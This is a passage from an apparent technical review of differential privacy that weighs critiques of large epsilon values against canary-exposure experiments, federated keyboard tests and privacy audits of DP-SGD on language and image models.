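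Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, argue that a large epsilon defeats the purpose of using a privacy model. The bound no longer shows that the output is safe, so someone has to test the output by attacking it. They add that most organisations that use such values skip this test and still describe their data as protected.

The argument goes too far when it is applied to every epsilon above zero on the ground that only zero gives perfect secrecy. At epsilon 0.1, the bound guarantees, without any test, that an attacker's 10% suspicion can't rise above 11%. k-anonymity doesn't give perfect secrecy either, since it allows a one-in-k chance of identifying somebody. But at epsilon 10 the bound permits near certainty, so the argument is correct that confidence has to come from something other than the bound.

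Blanco-Justicia and colleagues trained several models with DP-SGD at epsilons from 0.1 to more than 480 and ran a standard set of membership inference attacks on them. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the attacker's advantage was 0.64 against an unprotected model. With DP-SGD it stayed between 0.09 and 0.15, with no upward trend as epsilon rose. Ordinary techniques that stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely reduced the advantage to 0.10. They did so with 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for the best private model. The researchers concluded that even the smallest amount of noise countered practical attacks, but that the ordinary techniques were a better defense.

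The flat result may be due more to the attacks than to the models. At an epsilon of 0.11, the definition caps the true advantage at about 0.06, but the researchers measured 0.12 on CIFAR10 and 0.20 on a set of handwritten digits. They reported the highest figure from many attacks on many slices of the data, which favours lucky results and probably explains the excess. A test with errors this large is weak evidence on whether an epsilon of 480 is worse than 0.1.

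Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) discuss the general problem in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*. When an attack fails, the data may be safe or the attack may be too weak. If a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, it can miss a leak that affects several people in a thousand, because a few extra flags look like chance. They want researchers to validate each test first on cases where the amount of leakage is already known, as makers of medical diagnostics must.

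They also answer the claim that a test makes the proof pointless. The proof gives an upper limit on the leakage and a validated attack gives a lower one, so the actual leakage lies between them. Some testing is sensible even at a small epsilon, because a proof covers the algorithm as designed, and programmers can make mistakes when they implement it. European regulators may expect tests in any case. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board asks organisations to document their testing. Brännvall and colleagues note that the draft doesn't mention differential privacy, and they know of no data protection authority that has set acceptable values for its parameters.

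However, the two limits are useful together only if the upper one is low enough to rule out some levels of risk. If the attack found nothing and the proof permits near certainty, almost any level of risk remains possible. A team using epsilon 10 then relies on its test nearly as much as a team with no proof.

A panel of thirteen privacy experts reached a similar view about synthetic data, artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel agreed that epsilon is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to 0, and that data holders should run the same tests whether or not they use differential privacy. This isn't independent support for the critics, because Domingo-Ferrer was on the panel and the organisers recruited partly from the committee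 of a conference that his group's UNESCO chair had sponsored.

### Large epsilons and older methods

Cyffers argues that choosing epsilon is hard because judging privacy risk is hard, whatever method you use. People's intuitions about that risk have often been wrong. A postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87.1% of people in the 1990 US census, and researchers matched supposedly anonymous Netflix histories to public film-review profiles. Most people also reason badly about probabilities, so Cyffers thinks it unfair to demand a privacy measure that users can interpret. Users can't say how accurate a classifier needs to be either, but engineers still find accuracy useful.

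This answers the complaint that epsilon is hard to interpret, but not the complaint that a large one proves little. Unlike accuracy, which measures how a classifier performed, epsilon is an upper bound on privacy loss, and explaining a bound of 30 more clearly doesn't lower it. Experts may disagree about whether to use 1 or 3 because risk is hard to judge, but that difficulty isn't a reason to accept 30.

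Cyffers has a stronger argument about the alternatives, many of which lack two properties that differential privacy has at any epsilon. One is immunity to post-processing, which means that nobody can weaken the guarantee by manipulating the output without going back to the data. The other is composition, which k-anonymity lacks. Suppose two hospitals each publish a table that hides Alice in a group of ten patients, and epilepsy is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups. Anybody who knows that Alice attended both hospitals can infer that she has epilepsy, even though each table on its own is 10-anonymous.

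Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez concede that no other privacy model composes better than differential privacy. They propose probabilistic k-anonymity, a revised definition under which an intruder has at most a 1/k chance of linking a record to the right person, whatever other data the intruder has. Post-processing can't raise that chance. They also argue that the 1/k limit is meaningful at every value of k, unlike a large epsilon.

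But 1/k limits only identification, and an intruder may learn something sensitive about Alice without knowing which record is hers. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez therefore add further conditions, including one called l-diversity. In one of their examples, 1% of people in a dataset have a disease, and a group in which half the members have it scores perfectly on l-diversity. Yet anyone who knows that Alice is in that group can raise their belief that she has the disease from 1% to 50%. This multiplies the odds by 99, which differential privacy with a delta of zero would allow only at an epsilon of 4.6 or more. The two researchers acknowledge that a stricter condition, t-closeness, becomes meaningless at large parameter values, just as epsilon does.

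The critics therefore have no clearly better method to offer, and an organisation that is going to publish anyway may be right to prefer differential privacy with a large epsilon. Ted adds that practical attacks on such systems have done surprisingly badly so far, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. Ted also says that building one private system teaches a team skills that may let it use a smaller epsilon next time.

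Ted is right that operators can repair such a system by lowering epsilon. But many teams chose a large epsilon because smaller values made their results too inaccurate, so lowering it could make the product useless. The repair also protects only future releases. As Brännvall and colleagues point out, nobody can withdraw a published dataset or the weights of a model that other people have copied.

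More fundamentally, these are reasons to choose one method over another, and they don't show that the chosen method protects anybody. Ted prefers a large privacy budget to an infinite one and admits that this is "an opinionated philosophical stance". It means ranking methods by what we can prove about them, which may not match the actual risk, as with the exact count of people who floss. Somebody deciding whether to hand over medical records needs to know how likely the records are to leak, not just that the method is "better than k-anonymity".

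### What the name promises

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues call it "deceptive" to use the name differential privacy for guarantees this weak. Research on users gives the charge some support. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that people shared more in response to highly sensitive questions when told that differential privacy protected them. *I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) found that the descriptions in use shape people's expectations haphazardly and can mislead them, depending on the system. A company can use the same reassuring description at epsilon 0.1 and at 50. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) consider it vital to explain what epsilon implies to the people who contribute data, in order to avoid privacy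 theatre.

Cyffers shares the concern about misleading claims, citing Apple's daily budgets, but warns that a small epsilon can mislead too. Researchers can lower epsilon by protecting less. Some train a model mostly on public images and count only the last stage of training towards epsilon, even when the public and private images overlap. Others use "label differential privacy", which protects only the answer the model learns to predict. If the answer is whether somebody has a severe disease, this method treats their other health data as public, although an accurate model can infer the disease from it.

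Researchers can also lower epsilon by assuming more trust. Suppose 10,000 phones each add enough noise for a local epsilon of 10. By Cyffers's approximation, which divides by the square root of the number of participants, the same noise gives a central epsilon of about 0.1. Someone who picks a system for its smaller epsilon may therefore only be agreeing to trust a server. This shows that a small epsilon isn't sufficient for privacy and is a good reason not to rank systems by epsilon alone, but it doesn't show that a large epsilon is sufficient.

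If epsilon stays high after careful accounting, Cyffers suggests first looking for a better algorithm. If there isn't one, an organisation can still deploy the system "without claiming full privacy guarantees", in the hope that later mathematics will lower the bound. That hope is reasonable for a long training run, where the accounting may be loose, but not for a coin-flip survey, where it is already exact. Some tasks also inherently conflict with privacy. A model that chooses advertisements by predicting each user's clicks has to learn what it is supposed to hide, and Cyffers calls the use of differential privacy there "privacy-washing".

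The condition about claims gives the critics much of what they want on labelling. An organisation that accepted this condition could tell users that it adds noise, publish its epsilon and report how its test attacks performed, but it could not tell them that differential privacy guarantees their protection.

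## Canary experiments that found negligible exposure

Engineers can test whether a model leaks its training data by planting an invented secret, called a canary, in that data and checking whether it can be extracted from the trained model. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard version of this test. It also reported that an ordinary language model memorised its canary completely, while one trained with an epsilon of one billion showed almost no trace of it, which seems to vindicate very large epsilons.

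The network in "The Secret Sharer" had about 600,000 parameters, over a thousand times fewer than VaultGemma, and the keyboard studies that followed in 2020 also used very small models by current standards. These results are dated, but researchers still use exposure, the measure introduced in that paper.

### Ranking a planted secret

In one demonstration, Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a language model's training text. The nine digits were random, one of a billion possible combinations. After training, the researchers calculated the probability the model gave to each of the billion possible sentences and expressed it in bits, with fewer bits for a more probable sentence. The planted sentence had the fewest, at 14.63 bits. The runner-up had 18.56 bits and differed from the planted sentence by one digit.

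The comparison with other numbers is necessary because the raw score says little. Any decent model of English finds a nursery rhyme less surprising than four unrelated words, even if only the four words were in its training data. Exposure therefore depends on the canary's rank among all the candidates:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

With a billion candidates, a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30, one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1, and one ranked last has 0. Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying the most likely candidates first. At an exposure of 10, the attacker still needs about a million guesses.

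Scoring every candidate is slow, so the researchers usually scored a sample, fitted a smooth curve to the results and estimated the exposure from the curve. This estimate can slightly exceed the true maximum.

To check that exposure predicts whether a secret can be extracted in practice, Carlini and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the most likely complete string without trying every candidate. With about a billion candidates, the program always recovered the canary when its exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. They also ran it on models trained on Enron employees' emails, which contain real secrets, and recovered two credit card numbers and a social security number.

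Ordinary methods for preventing overfitting, including weight decay, dropout and lower numerical precision, didn't stop the canary from being extractable, because the model memorised it early, while its predictions on new text were still improving. This counts against Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' conclusion that such methods protect better than DP-SGD. Their attacks measured how well an attacker could recognise training examples in general, and a method can do well on that test while leaving a rare secret exposed.

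### Seven private models

For the main experiment, the researchers used the Penn Treebank, a 5-megabyte collection of financial news, with one canary added. They trained seven models with DP-SGD for 100 passes through the data, at a delta of 10⁻⁹. Six used the RMSProp optimiser, which adapts the size of each update, and one used plain gradient descent. They also trained two models without privacy protection.

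In the table, a lower test loss means better predictions on new text. The last column, calculated from the exposure, gives the probability that a number the model had never seen would score at least as high as the canary.

| Training | Epsilon | Test loss | Exposure | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, RMSProp | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 | 47% |
| Private, RMSProp | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 | 20% |
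| Private, RMSProp | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Private, RMSProp | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 | 23% |
| Private, RMSProp | 200 million | 1.32 | 3.2 | 11% |
| Private, RMSProp | 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 | 14% |
| Private, plain | Infinite | 2.11 | 3.6 | 8% |
| Not private, plain | None | 1.86 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| Not private, RMSProp | None | 1.17 | 31.0 | One in a billion |

The search program recovered the canary only from the last model. In the model with an epsilon of one billion, about 144 million other numbers were at least as likely as the planted one. The infinite epsilon means the noise was too small for the accounting program to give a finite bound.

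In this table, raising epsilon from 0.65 to one billion cut the test loss from 44% above the unprotected model's to 8% above it, while exposure barely changed. Carlini and colleagues wrote that exposure was negligible even at epsilons that "offer no meaningful theoretical guarantees."

The unprotected model trained with plain gradient descent predicted new text worse than any of the private RMSProp models, yet its canary reached an exposure of 9.5. The private models' negligible exposure therefore can't be due only to learning less overall.

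The researchers think clipping and a little noise can be very effective if they weaken the signal from unique data. Thousands of training examples together push the model towards common spellings and phrases, but only one pushes it towards the canary. Clipping limits the size of that one push at each step, and the noise can then mask it. The experiment didn't include a model with clipping alone, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the noise. But there was very little noise at an epsilon of one billion, which suggests that much of the effect came from clipping.

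They also pointed out that newer proofs, under extra assumptions, could lower such epsilons by orders of magnitude. But an epsilon of one billion could fall by several orders of magnitude and still provide no meaningful guarantee.

### What one canary can rule out

If a model has learned nothing about a canary, the canary is equally likely to have any rank. Half of such canaries rank in the top half, which gives them an exposure of at least 1, a quarter have an exposure of at least 2, and the probability of an exposure of at least x is 2^−x. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that the average exposure by chance is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, and recommends comparing every result with this baseline.

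By that standard, the private model with an exposure of 3.2 is unremarkable, since one in nine unseen numbers would score at least as high. The seven private scores average 2.4, which is a little high. Seven independent scores would average at least that much by chance about one time in twenty, so there may be a faint trace of memorisation. But if the researchers planted the same number every time, the scores aren't independent, because a number with a high probability under one model will tend to have a high probability under the others.

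A low score from one canary doesn't show that other secrets are safe. Suppose a training method leaves one secret in five fully extractable. A test with a single canary would miss this 80% of the time, and seven separate tests would all miss it 21% of the time. By contrast, a single canary with an exposure of 31 is overwhelming evidence of memorisation, because chance would produce it about once in a billion tries. The Penn Treebank experiment therefore proves that the unprotected model leaked and that the private models leaked little about one particular number. It can't rule out modest leakage from the private models, or severe leakage of a minority of secrets.

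### From exposure to epsilon

With many canaries, exposure can provide information about epsilon itself. Jagielski derives this connection by treating the test as a membership inference attack. The researcher plants many canaries and holds out n similar strings, called references, that the model never sees. E is the median exposure of the canaries.

The attacker guesses that a string was in the training data if the model finds it likelier than the median canary. Half the canaries pass this test by definition, so the true positive rate is 1/2. The false positive rate is the share of references that pass, and because of how exposure is defined, this share is 2^−E. With delta at zero, e^ε caps the ratio of these two rates, which gives

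ε ≥ ln 2 × (E − 1).

A median exposure of 1, the value expected by chance, gives a lower bound of zero on epsilon, while a median of 11 would give a lower bound of 6.9. The exposure of 3.2 came from a single canary, but even if it had been the median of many, the lower bound would have been only 1.5.

The formula also limits what such a test can prove. No canary can rank higher than first, so the median exposure can't exceed log₂ n, and the lower bound on epsilon can't exceed ln(n/2). *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks each canary against 256 alternatives. With simple ranking, a test of that size can't prove a lower bound above 4.9, even if the model has memorised every canary. The maximum is 13.8 with two million references and 20 with a billion. Even a perfect attack on the Penn Treebank models therefore couldn't have distinguished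 an epsilon of 20 from an epsilon of a billion.

Jagielski warns that the two rates are estimated from a sample, so a valid bound has to allow for sampling error, and that the median can be low even when a few canaries are badly exposed. He also recommends adjusting each score for how likely the string would be anyway, for instance under a model that never saw it, because natural differences in likelihood add noise to the ranking. He notes that this adjustment can raise exposure significantly.

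Researchers often plant each canary several times to make memorisation easier to detect, which requires another correction. If the privacy unit is one record, the guarantee for a canary with ten copies is only 10ε, so the tester has to divide the lower bound by ten. A median exposure of 11 would then show only that epsilon is at least 0.69 per record. When a model doesn't reveal a secret that appeared 50 times, that secret is much better protected than the model's epsilon guarantees.

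### Canaries spread over many phones

Google's engineers adapted the test to keyboards. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to a batch of phones, each phone trains it on its own stored text, and the server averages the changes the phones send back. Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning* with posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, divided among about 392,000 users.

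They planted 90 canaries, each made of five random words, such as "qualifier winded alike configs txt". Between 4 and 103 users shared each canary, and the number of copies ranged from 13 to about 24,500. They then ran two tests. In the first, a canary counted as memorised if the model, given the canary's first word, ranked the rest above two million random alternatives. In the second, an extraction attempt, the model had to complete the canary from its first word.

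The researchers also trained models on shuffled data, where each artificial user held a random mixture of posts. The table shows how many of the 90 canaries each test found.

| Training | Epsilon per user | Real users: ranked first | Real users: completed | Shuffled: ranked first | Shuffled: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 passes, no protection | None | 26 | 2 | 65 | 58 |
| 100 passes, clipping only | Infinite | 11 | 0 | 58 | 49 |
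| 100 passes, clipping and noise | 18.8 | 12 | 0 | 48 | 42 |
| 10 passes, clipping only | Infinite | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 |
| 10 passes, clipping and noise | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 18 |

The researchers call an epsilon of 18.8 a strong guarantee for each user, although it lets one user's data make an outcome up to 146 million times as likely. The results only partly support them, and epsilon was a poor guide to what the model memorised in these runs. With real users, the researchers could not extract any canaries at 18.8, or with clipping alone, when epsilon was infinite. In another test, the count fell from 12 canaries to none at an epsilon of 5.6. It fell to none without noise too, so the drop came from the shorter training, which also made the model less accurate.

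On the shuffled data, the model completed 42 of the 90 canaries at the same epsilon of 18.8. Shuffling had spread the copies of each phrase across many more artificial users, and the guarantee limits how much each user can influence the model, not how much a phrase shared by many users can. The same problem would affect someone whose secret appears in other people's messages.

The first test also uses a strict threshold for memorisation. It would not count a canary ranked 20th out of two million, even though that canary's exposure would be 16.6 and chance would rank it that high only once in 100,000 tries. A count of zero memorised canaries therefore doesn't mean that exposure was negligible.

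### Tests on Google's own products

Carlini and colleagues had already used canaries on Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. They inserted random word sequences, each between 1 and 10,000 times, into a training set of billions of word sequences. The rarest had no measurable exposure, and those inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. The researchers suggested that Google could use such results to decide how much clipping and noise to add to make exposure unmeasurable.

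In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) planted canaries while training a Spanish model for Gboard on real phones. Training took about three weeks and ran for 2,000 rounds, with 20,000 devices in each. They added 189 simulated devices carrying 27 canaries, each made of five random words. The simulated devices were always available, so each took part in about 1,150 rounds. If Google's estimate of four million phones is right, a typical real phone took part in about ten.

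The table gives the rank of each canary among two million random alternatives, with three canaries for each combination.

| Devices sharing the canary | 1 copy per device | 14 copies per device | 200 copies per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 637,000; 1.55 million; 1.6 million | 1,600; 41,000; 542,000 | 270,000; 347,000; 894,000 |
| 4 | 281,000; 308,000; 1.37 million | 1; 16; 762 | 263; 904; 4,900 |
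| 16 | 3,700; 112,000; 129,000 | 1; 1; 1 | 1; 1; 1 |

The model was given the first two words of each of the 27 canaries, and for seven of them the correct ending was among its five most likely completions. Six of these canaries were each on 16 devices, and the seventh was on four. The engineers concluded that the model had very low unintended memorisation, and added that a keyboard may need to learn a phrase that enough people use.

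None of the nine canaries that each appeared on only one device came close to being extracted. These are the canaries that a per-user guarantee would cover. But one of them ranked about 1,600th, an exposure of 10.3. The probability that any of nine unseen phrases would rank that high is about 0.7%, so the model had probably picked up a trace of that device's text. This trace isn't enough to reveal the phrase to a stranger, but it could help someone who already suspected what the phrase was. The simulated device took part in training over a hundred times as often as a typical phone, so a real user's risk would be lower.

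Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't claim an epsilon for this model. The proof requires the server to choose phones uniformly at random from a known population, but phones connect only when they are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. If the server had chosen phones that way, epsilon would have been 5.36 with a population of four million phones and 9.86 with two million. Even those values would have guaranteed little for the canaries on 16 devices. The researchers calculate that an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁸ for each user become an epsilon of 16 and a delta of 0.53 for a group of 16.

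The researchers acknowledged that their test was hard to repeat because training took three weeks, and that a more sophisticated technique, such as one that inspects the model's parameters, might reveal more.

Google later moved beyond relying on tests alone by switching to a training algorithm whose privacy proof, as Xu and colleagues explain, doesn't need uniform sampling. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), the first keyboard model with a formal guarantee went into use in February 2022, again for Spanish, with a ρ of 0.81. That converts to an epsilon of about 6.9 at a delta of 10⁻⁵, or 9.5 at 10⁻¹⁰. By 2023, Google required differential privacy for every new Gboard language model.

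### Larger models and better canaries

Canary tests on current language models give a similar result at moderate epsilons. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on data containing 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times. The attacker knew the text before each secret and asked the model to continue it.

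Without protection, LLaMA-3.2-1B leaked 64% of the secrets that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared twenty times. With DP-SGD at an epsilon of 5 per example, none of the four models leaked anything in 9,600 attempts, and no attempts succeeded at an epsilon of 3 or 8 either. For a secret with 50 copies, an epsilon of 5 grows to 250, so the models again leaked far less than the guarantee allows.

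This experiment also tested clipping without noise, which the Penn Treebank experiment had not done. Clipping alone delayed the leaks in some models but didn't prevent them. At 50 copies, LLaMA leaked every secret with clipping alone, and Gemma-3-1B leaked 83%, more than the 62% it leaked with no protection. The noise therefore mattered a great deal here, but Noor and colleagues tested no epsilon above 8, so their result doesn't show that the tiny amount of noise used at an epsilon of one billion would be enough for these models.

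Some of the protection may have come from poor learning. On a three-way reasoning task, VaultGemma's accuracy fell from 64% with clipping alone to 32% with DP-SGD, which is no better than guessing. Gemma-2-2B is more convincing, because its accuracy stayed at 74% and still none of its secrets were extracted. But each model's training data contained only 80 secrets that were each repeated 50 times. If the secrets are independent, extracting none of 80 is compatible with a true extraction rate of nearly 4%.

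Exposure was a mediocre predictor of which secrets an attacker could extract. In pairs of one secret that leaked and one that didn't, the leaked secret had the higher exposure only 69% of the time. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), another canary study, warns that its measurements do not guarantee privacy for natural records.

The result of a test also depends on the choice of canary. Carlini and colleagues advised testers to approximate the worst case with strings very unlike the rest of the data, and the early keyboard tests used random words. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) found that random strings are often too strange for a lightly fine-tuned model to learn. Unusual but readable text, written by a language model set to choose less likely words, was easier to memorise. In the paper's tests with differential privacy,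 these canaries leaked in cases where every older design had shown no significant leakage.

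## What stronger attacks and privacy audits found

In the canary experiments, researchers tried to extract a planted secret from a trained model. In a privacy audit, the attacker has the easier task of telling whether the canary was in the training data. The auditor then converts the attacker's success rate into a lower bound on epsilon. If this bound is close to the epsilon from the accounting, the accounting is nearly tight, and nobody can excuse a large epsilon by saying that the real leakage is much smaller. If the bound is far lower, either the model leaks little or the attack was weak.

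### How an audit works

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, built attacks to find out whether DP-SGD protects data better than its proof guarantees. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, extended the method to six attackers of increasing power. The basic procedure is:

1. Choose a dataset and a canary, such as a blank image or a photograph with the wrong label.
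2. Train many models with the canary and equally many without it, using fresh random noise each time.
3. Attack every model. Usually the attacker measures how badly the model predicts the canary's label, and guesses "it was included" if the error is below some threshold.
4. Count the right and wrong guesses, and calculate the lowest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate that are reasonably compatible with those counts.
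5. Put these two limits into the formula ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

The formula is the error-rate version of the definition of differential privacy, solved for epsilon.

The confidence limits in step 4 can greatly reduce the lower bound on epsilon. Nasr and colleagues' weakest attacker tried to tell whether one ordinary photograph was in the training data of models with a proven epsilon of 4. The attacker correctly flagged 1.7% of the models trained on the photograph and raised a false alarm on 0.2% of the others. The ratio of these rates is 8.5, and its logarithm gives an epsilon estimate of 2.1. But with 1,000 models of each kind, 0.2% means two false alarms, which could happen by chance even if the true rate were 0.7%. The true rate of correct detections could be as low as 1%. Allowing for both uncertainties reduces the lower bound to 0.31.

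### The ceiling on what an audit can prove

Suppose an attack flags every member and makes no mistakes on 1,000 non-members. Its true false positive rate could still be 0.3%, because an attack with that rate would make no mistakes on 1,000 non-members about 5% of the time. The lower bound on epsilon is therefore ln(1/0.003), or about 5.8, however large the true epsilon is. Nasr and colleagues used slightly stricter limits and give their maximum lower bound as 5.60.

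Each extra unit of epsilon that an audit tries to prove requires 2.7 times as many trials. Proving that epsilon is at least 8 takes about 9,000 trials with non-members (examples left out of the training data), and proving that it is at least 16 takes about 27 million. In the basic procedure, every trial is a complete training run. Even on small networks, the runs for the weakest attacker alone took 3,000 hours of GPU time.

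Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, overcame this limit by using what they knew about the noise. If the attacker's measurements follow one bell curve with the canary and another of the same width without it, the distance between the curves determines every possible combination of error rates. The auditor can estimate that distance from common outcomes and calculate how often the rare, most revealing ones occur. In a simple case, this gave a close estimate from 1,000 observations, while the plain formula needed 100 million. The researchers also treated each training step as a separate observation, which cut the number of training runs from thousands to two.

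The plain formula can make even the best possible attack look weak. With Gaussian noise at an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, such an attack identifies only 31% of members at a false positive rate of 23%, so the formula gives an epsilon of 0.3 instead of 1.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) challenge these shortcuts in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*. They prove that the bell-curve assumption can fail when training uses random batches or when the attacker doesn't see the intermediate steps. They also criticise the common practice of choosing the attack's threshold on the same models used to measure its success. Nasr and colleagues had themselves called this practice technically invalid.

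In one of their own audits, Modi and colleagues tested models that recognise handwritten digits and had a proven epsilon of 10. With both shortcuts, they measured 3.71. When they used separate models to choose the threshold and applied strict confidence limits, they could certify only between 0.07 and 0.67. Many published "tight" audits are therefore good estimates rather than certified minimums. But the smaller figures don't show that the models are safer, because the researchers trained only 400 models, too few to prove much.

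### Attackers who see only the finished model

*Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) found a very wide gap between proven epsilons and the leakage that inference attacks could detect. Nasr and colleagues write that researchers have often relied on such a gap to justify nearly meaningless guarantees. They point out that a weak attack would produce the same gap.

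Changing the canary can greatly change the epsilon that an audit measures. Modi and colleagues audited a small network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs at a proven epsilon of 10. They measured an epsilon of 0.47 when the canary was a photograph with a random wrong label, and 2.93 when they used a design by Jagielski and colleagues that places the canary in the direction where the training data vary least. The training method was the same in both tests, so the first made the network look safer because its canary was a poor choice.

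Stronger attacks have also revealed more leakage from language models. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda and colleagues (2025) designed canaries, which are test examples inserted into the training data, to be easy to memorise. In a small unprotected model, their attack detected 49.6% of the canaries at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for an earlier design. On a model with a proven epsilon of 4, they measured an epsilon of about 1 without seeing the intermediate steps of training or training extra models for comparison.

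In 2023, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 image models with a canary and 1,000 without it, each with a proven epsilon of 8. The highest epsilon they could measure from the finished models was about 1.6. The measured epsilon was much lower for another type of network and for shopping records, and they detected no leakage on images made of random pixels. The network that leaked most was also the most accurate, at over 70%, while the other network and the model of shopping records stayed below 50%. A private model may therefore leak little partly because it has learned little, and a more useful model with the same epsilon might leak more.

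They also tested clipping without noise. Clipping seemed to provide much of the protection in the Penn Treebank result, where a canary had negligible exposure at an epsilon of one billion. But in the image models, clipping alone gave no real protection. The measured epsilon was between 23 and 41, and the test could register at most 44. These values depend on the bell-curve assumption, which is doubtful without noise, but the attacker must have separated the two groups of models almost perfectly to get values this high. Clipping therefore can't be relied on to hide a canary chosen to stand out, even if it hid one random number in a small language model.

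### From 300 to 2 by hiding the intermediate steps

The best evidence in favour of large epsilons comes from *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023). Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues trained a word-prediction model on Stack Overflow posts from 341,000 users, each of whom took part in one round. They added 1,000 simulated users, who each sent back an update in a random direction instead of training on text. They then measured how closely the finished model lined up with each of these directions.

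In a space with four million dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost exactly at right angles, so the researchers knew what the measurements would look like for users who had never taken part. They therefore didn't need to train any models without the canaries. The extra users reduced the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

There are separate estimates for an attacker who sees every update to the model and for one who sees only the final version.

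| Proven epsilon | Estimate, all updates seen | Estimate, final model only | 95% lower bound, final model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (clipping only) | 45,800 | 4.60 | 2.88 |
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

At a proven epsilon of 300, the attacker who saw everything could almost always identify participants, while the attacker who saw only the final model learned about as much as an epsilon of 2 would allow. A little noise was enough to make this difference, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. The model correctly predicted the next word 25.3% of the time without noise, 24.0% at a proven epsilon of 194, and 20.6% at 28.9. These results give a team that publishes only its final model and wants accuracy near 24% a real argument for an epsilon in the hundreds.

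Still, the researchers stress that these are estimates, not bounds. One of them, 382, is higher than the proven maximum of 300. Low estimates for the final model are reassuring only if no better attack exists. The attack's success when it could see every update suggests that it is strong, but doesn't prove that it is the best attack on a finished model. Each canary also took part only once. The estimates rose sharply when the researchers let canaries take part two, four or eight times, and a typical phone in Google's Spanish keyboard training took part about ten times.

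Later work has weakened the idea that hiding the intermediate steps is enough. Modi and colleagues cite two audits that came close to the proven epsilon even though the attacker saw only the final model. In one, by Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), the canary was an ordinary training example, but the auditors chose the model's starting parameters to make it stand out. In the other, the attacker could choose the canary's gradient directly. Neither audit describes an outsider querying a normally trained model, but they show that hiding the steps doesn't by itself guarantee a smaller epsilon. Any proof that it helps will need further assumptions about the model or the attacker.

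### Attackers who see every step

The proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees every update and can replace one person's gradient with anything. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker these powers in 2023. At each step they added a canary gradient that changed a single model parameter by the largest amount clipping allows, then checked whether that parameter had moved. The rest of the training data was ordinary. The table shows their measurements on CIFAR-10 with one network, using the plain formula and two versions of their new method.

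| Proven epsilon | Plain formula | New method, strict limits | New method, Bayesian limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

With the new method, the measured epsilon is close to the proven one, even when the proven value is 16. At the more cautious estimate of 11, one person's data could still make an outcome about 69,000 times as likely. The results were similar for purchase records and random images, so the leakage doesn't depend on an unusual dataset. When the attacker could insert images but not gradients, the measured epsilon was still close to proven values below 10 for one type of network, but not for another.

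In 2021, Nasr and colleagues measured an epsilon of less than 1 on CIFAR-10 at a proven epsilon of 8, with an attacker who could insert gradients and see every training step. Two years later, they measured about 6 or 7. The estimate rose because the attacks and statistics had improved, while DP-SGD itself hadn't changed. The 2021 figure had therefore greatly understated the true leakage.

The 2021 study came close to the proven value only when the attacker could also choose the whole dataset. The researchers used images that the untrained network already labelled perfectly, and set the learning rate to zero so that the model never changed. Only the added noise then obscured the canary, and they measured an epsilon of 3.6, against a proven value of 4. Nobody would train a real model this way, but the proof covers this case, so mathematicians can't prove a much lower epsilon for DP-SGD unless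 they assume a weaker attacker or change the algorithm.

This removes one justification for large epsilons. Carlini and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that newer proofs might reduce their enormous values by orders of magnitude. Nasr and colleagues replied that, under the existing assumptions, better accounting had already reduced epsilon about as far as it could. They also rejected the general claim that exposure will be negligible even when epsilon is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. They accept that attackers with realistic powers currently do much worse than the proof allows, but say stronger attackers might do better.

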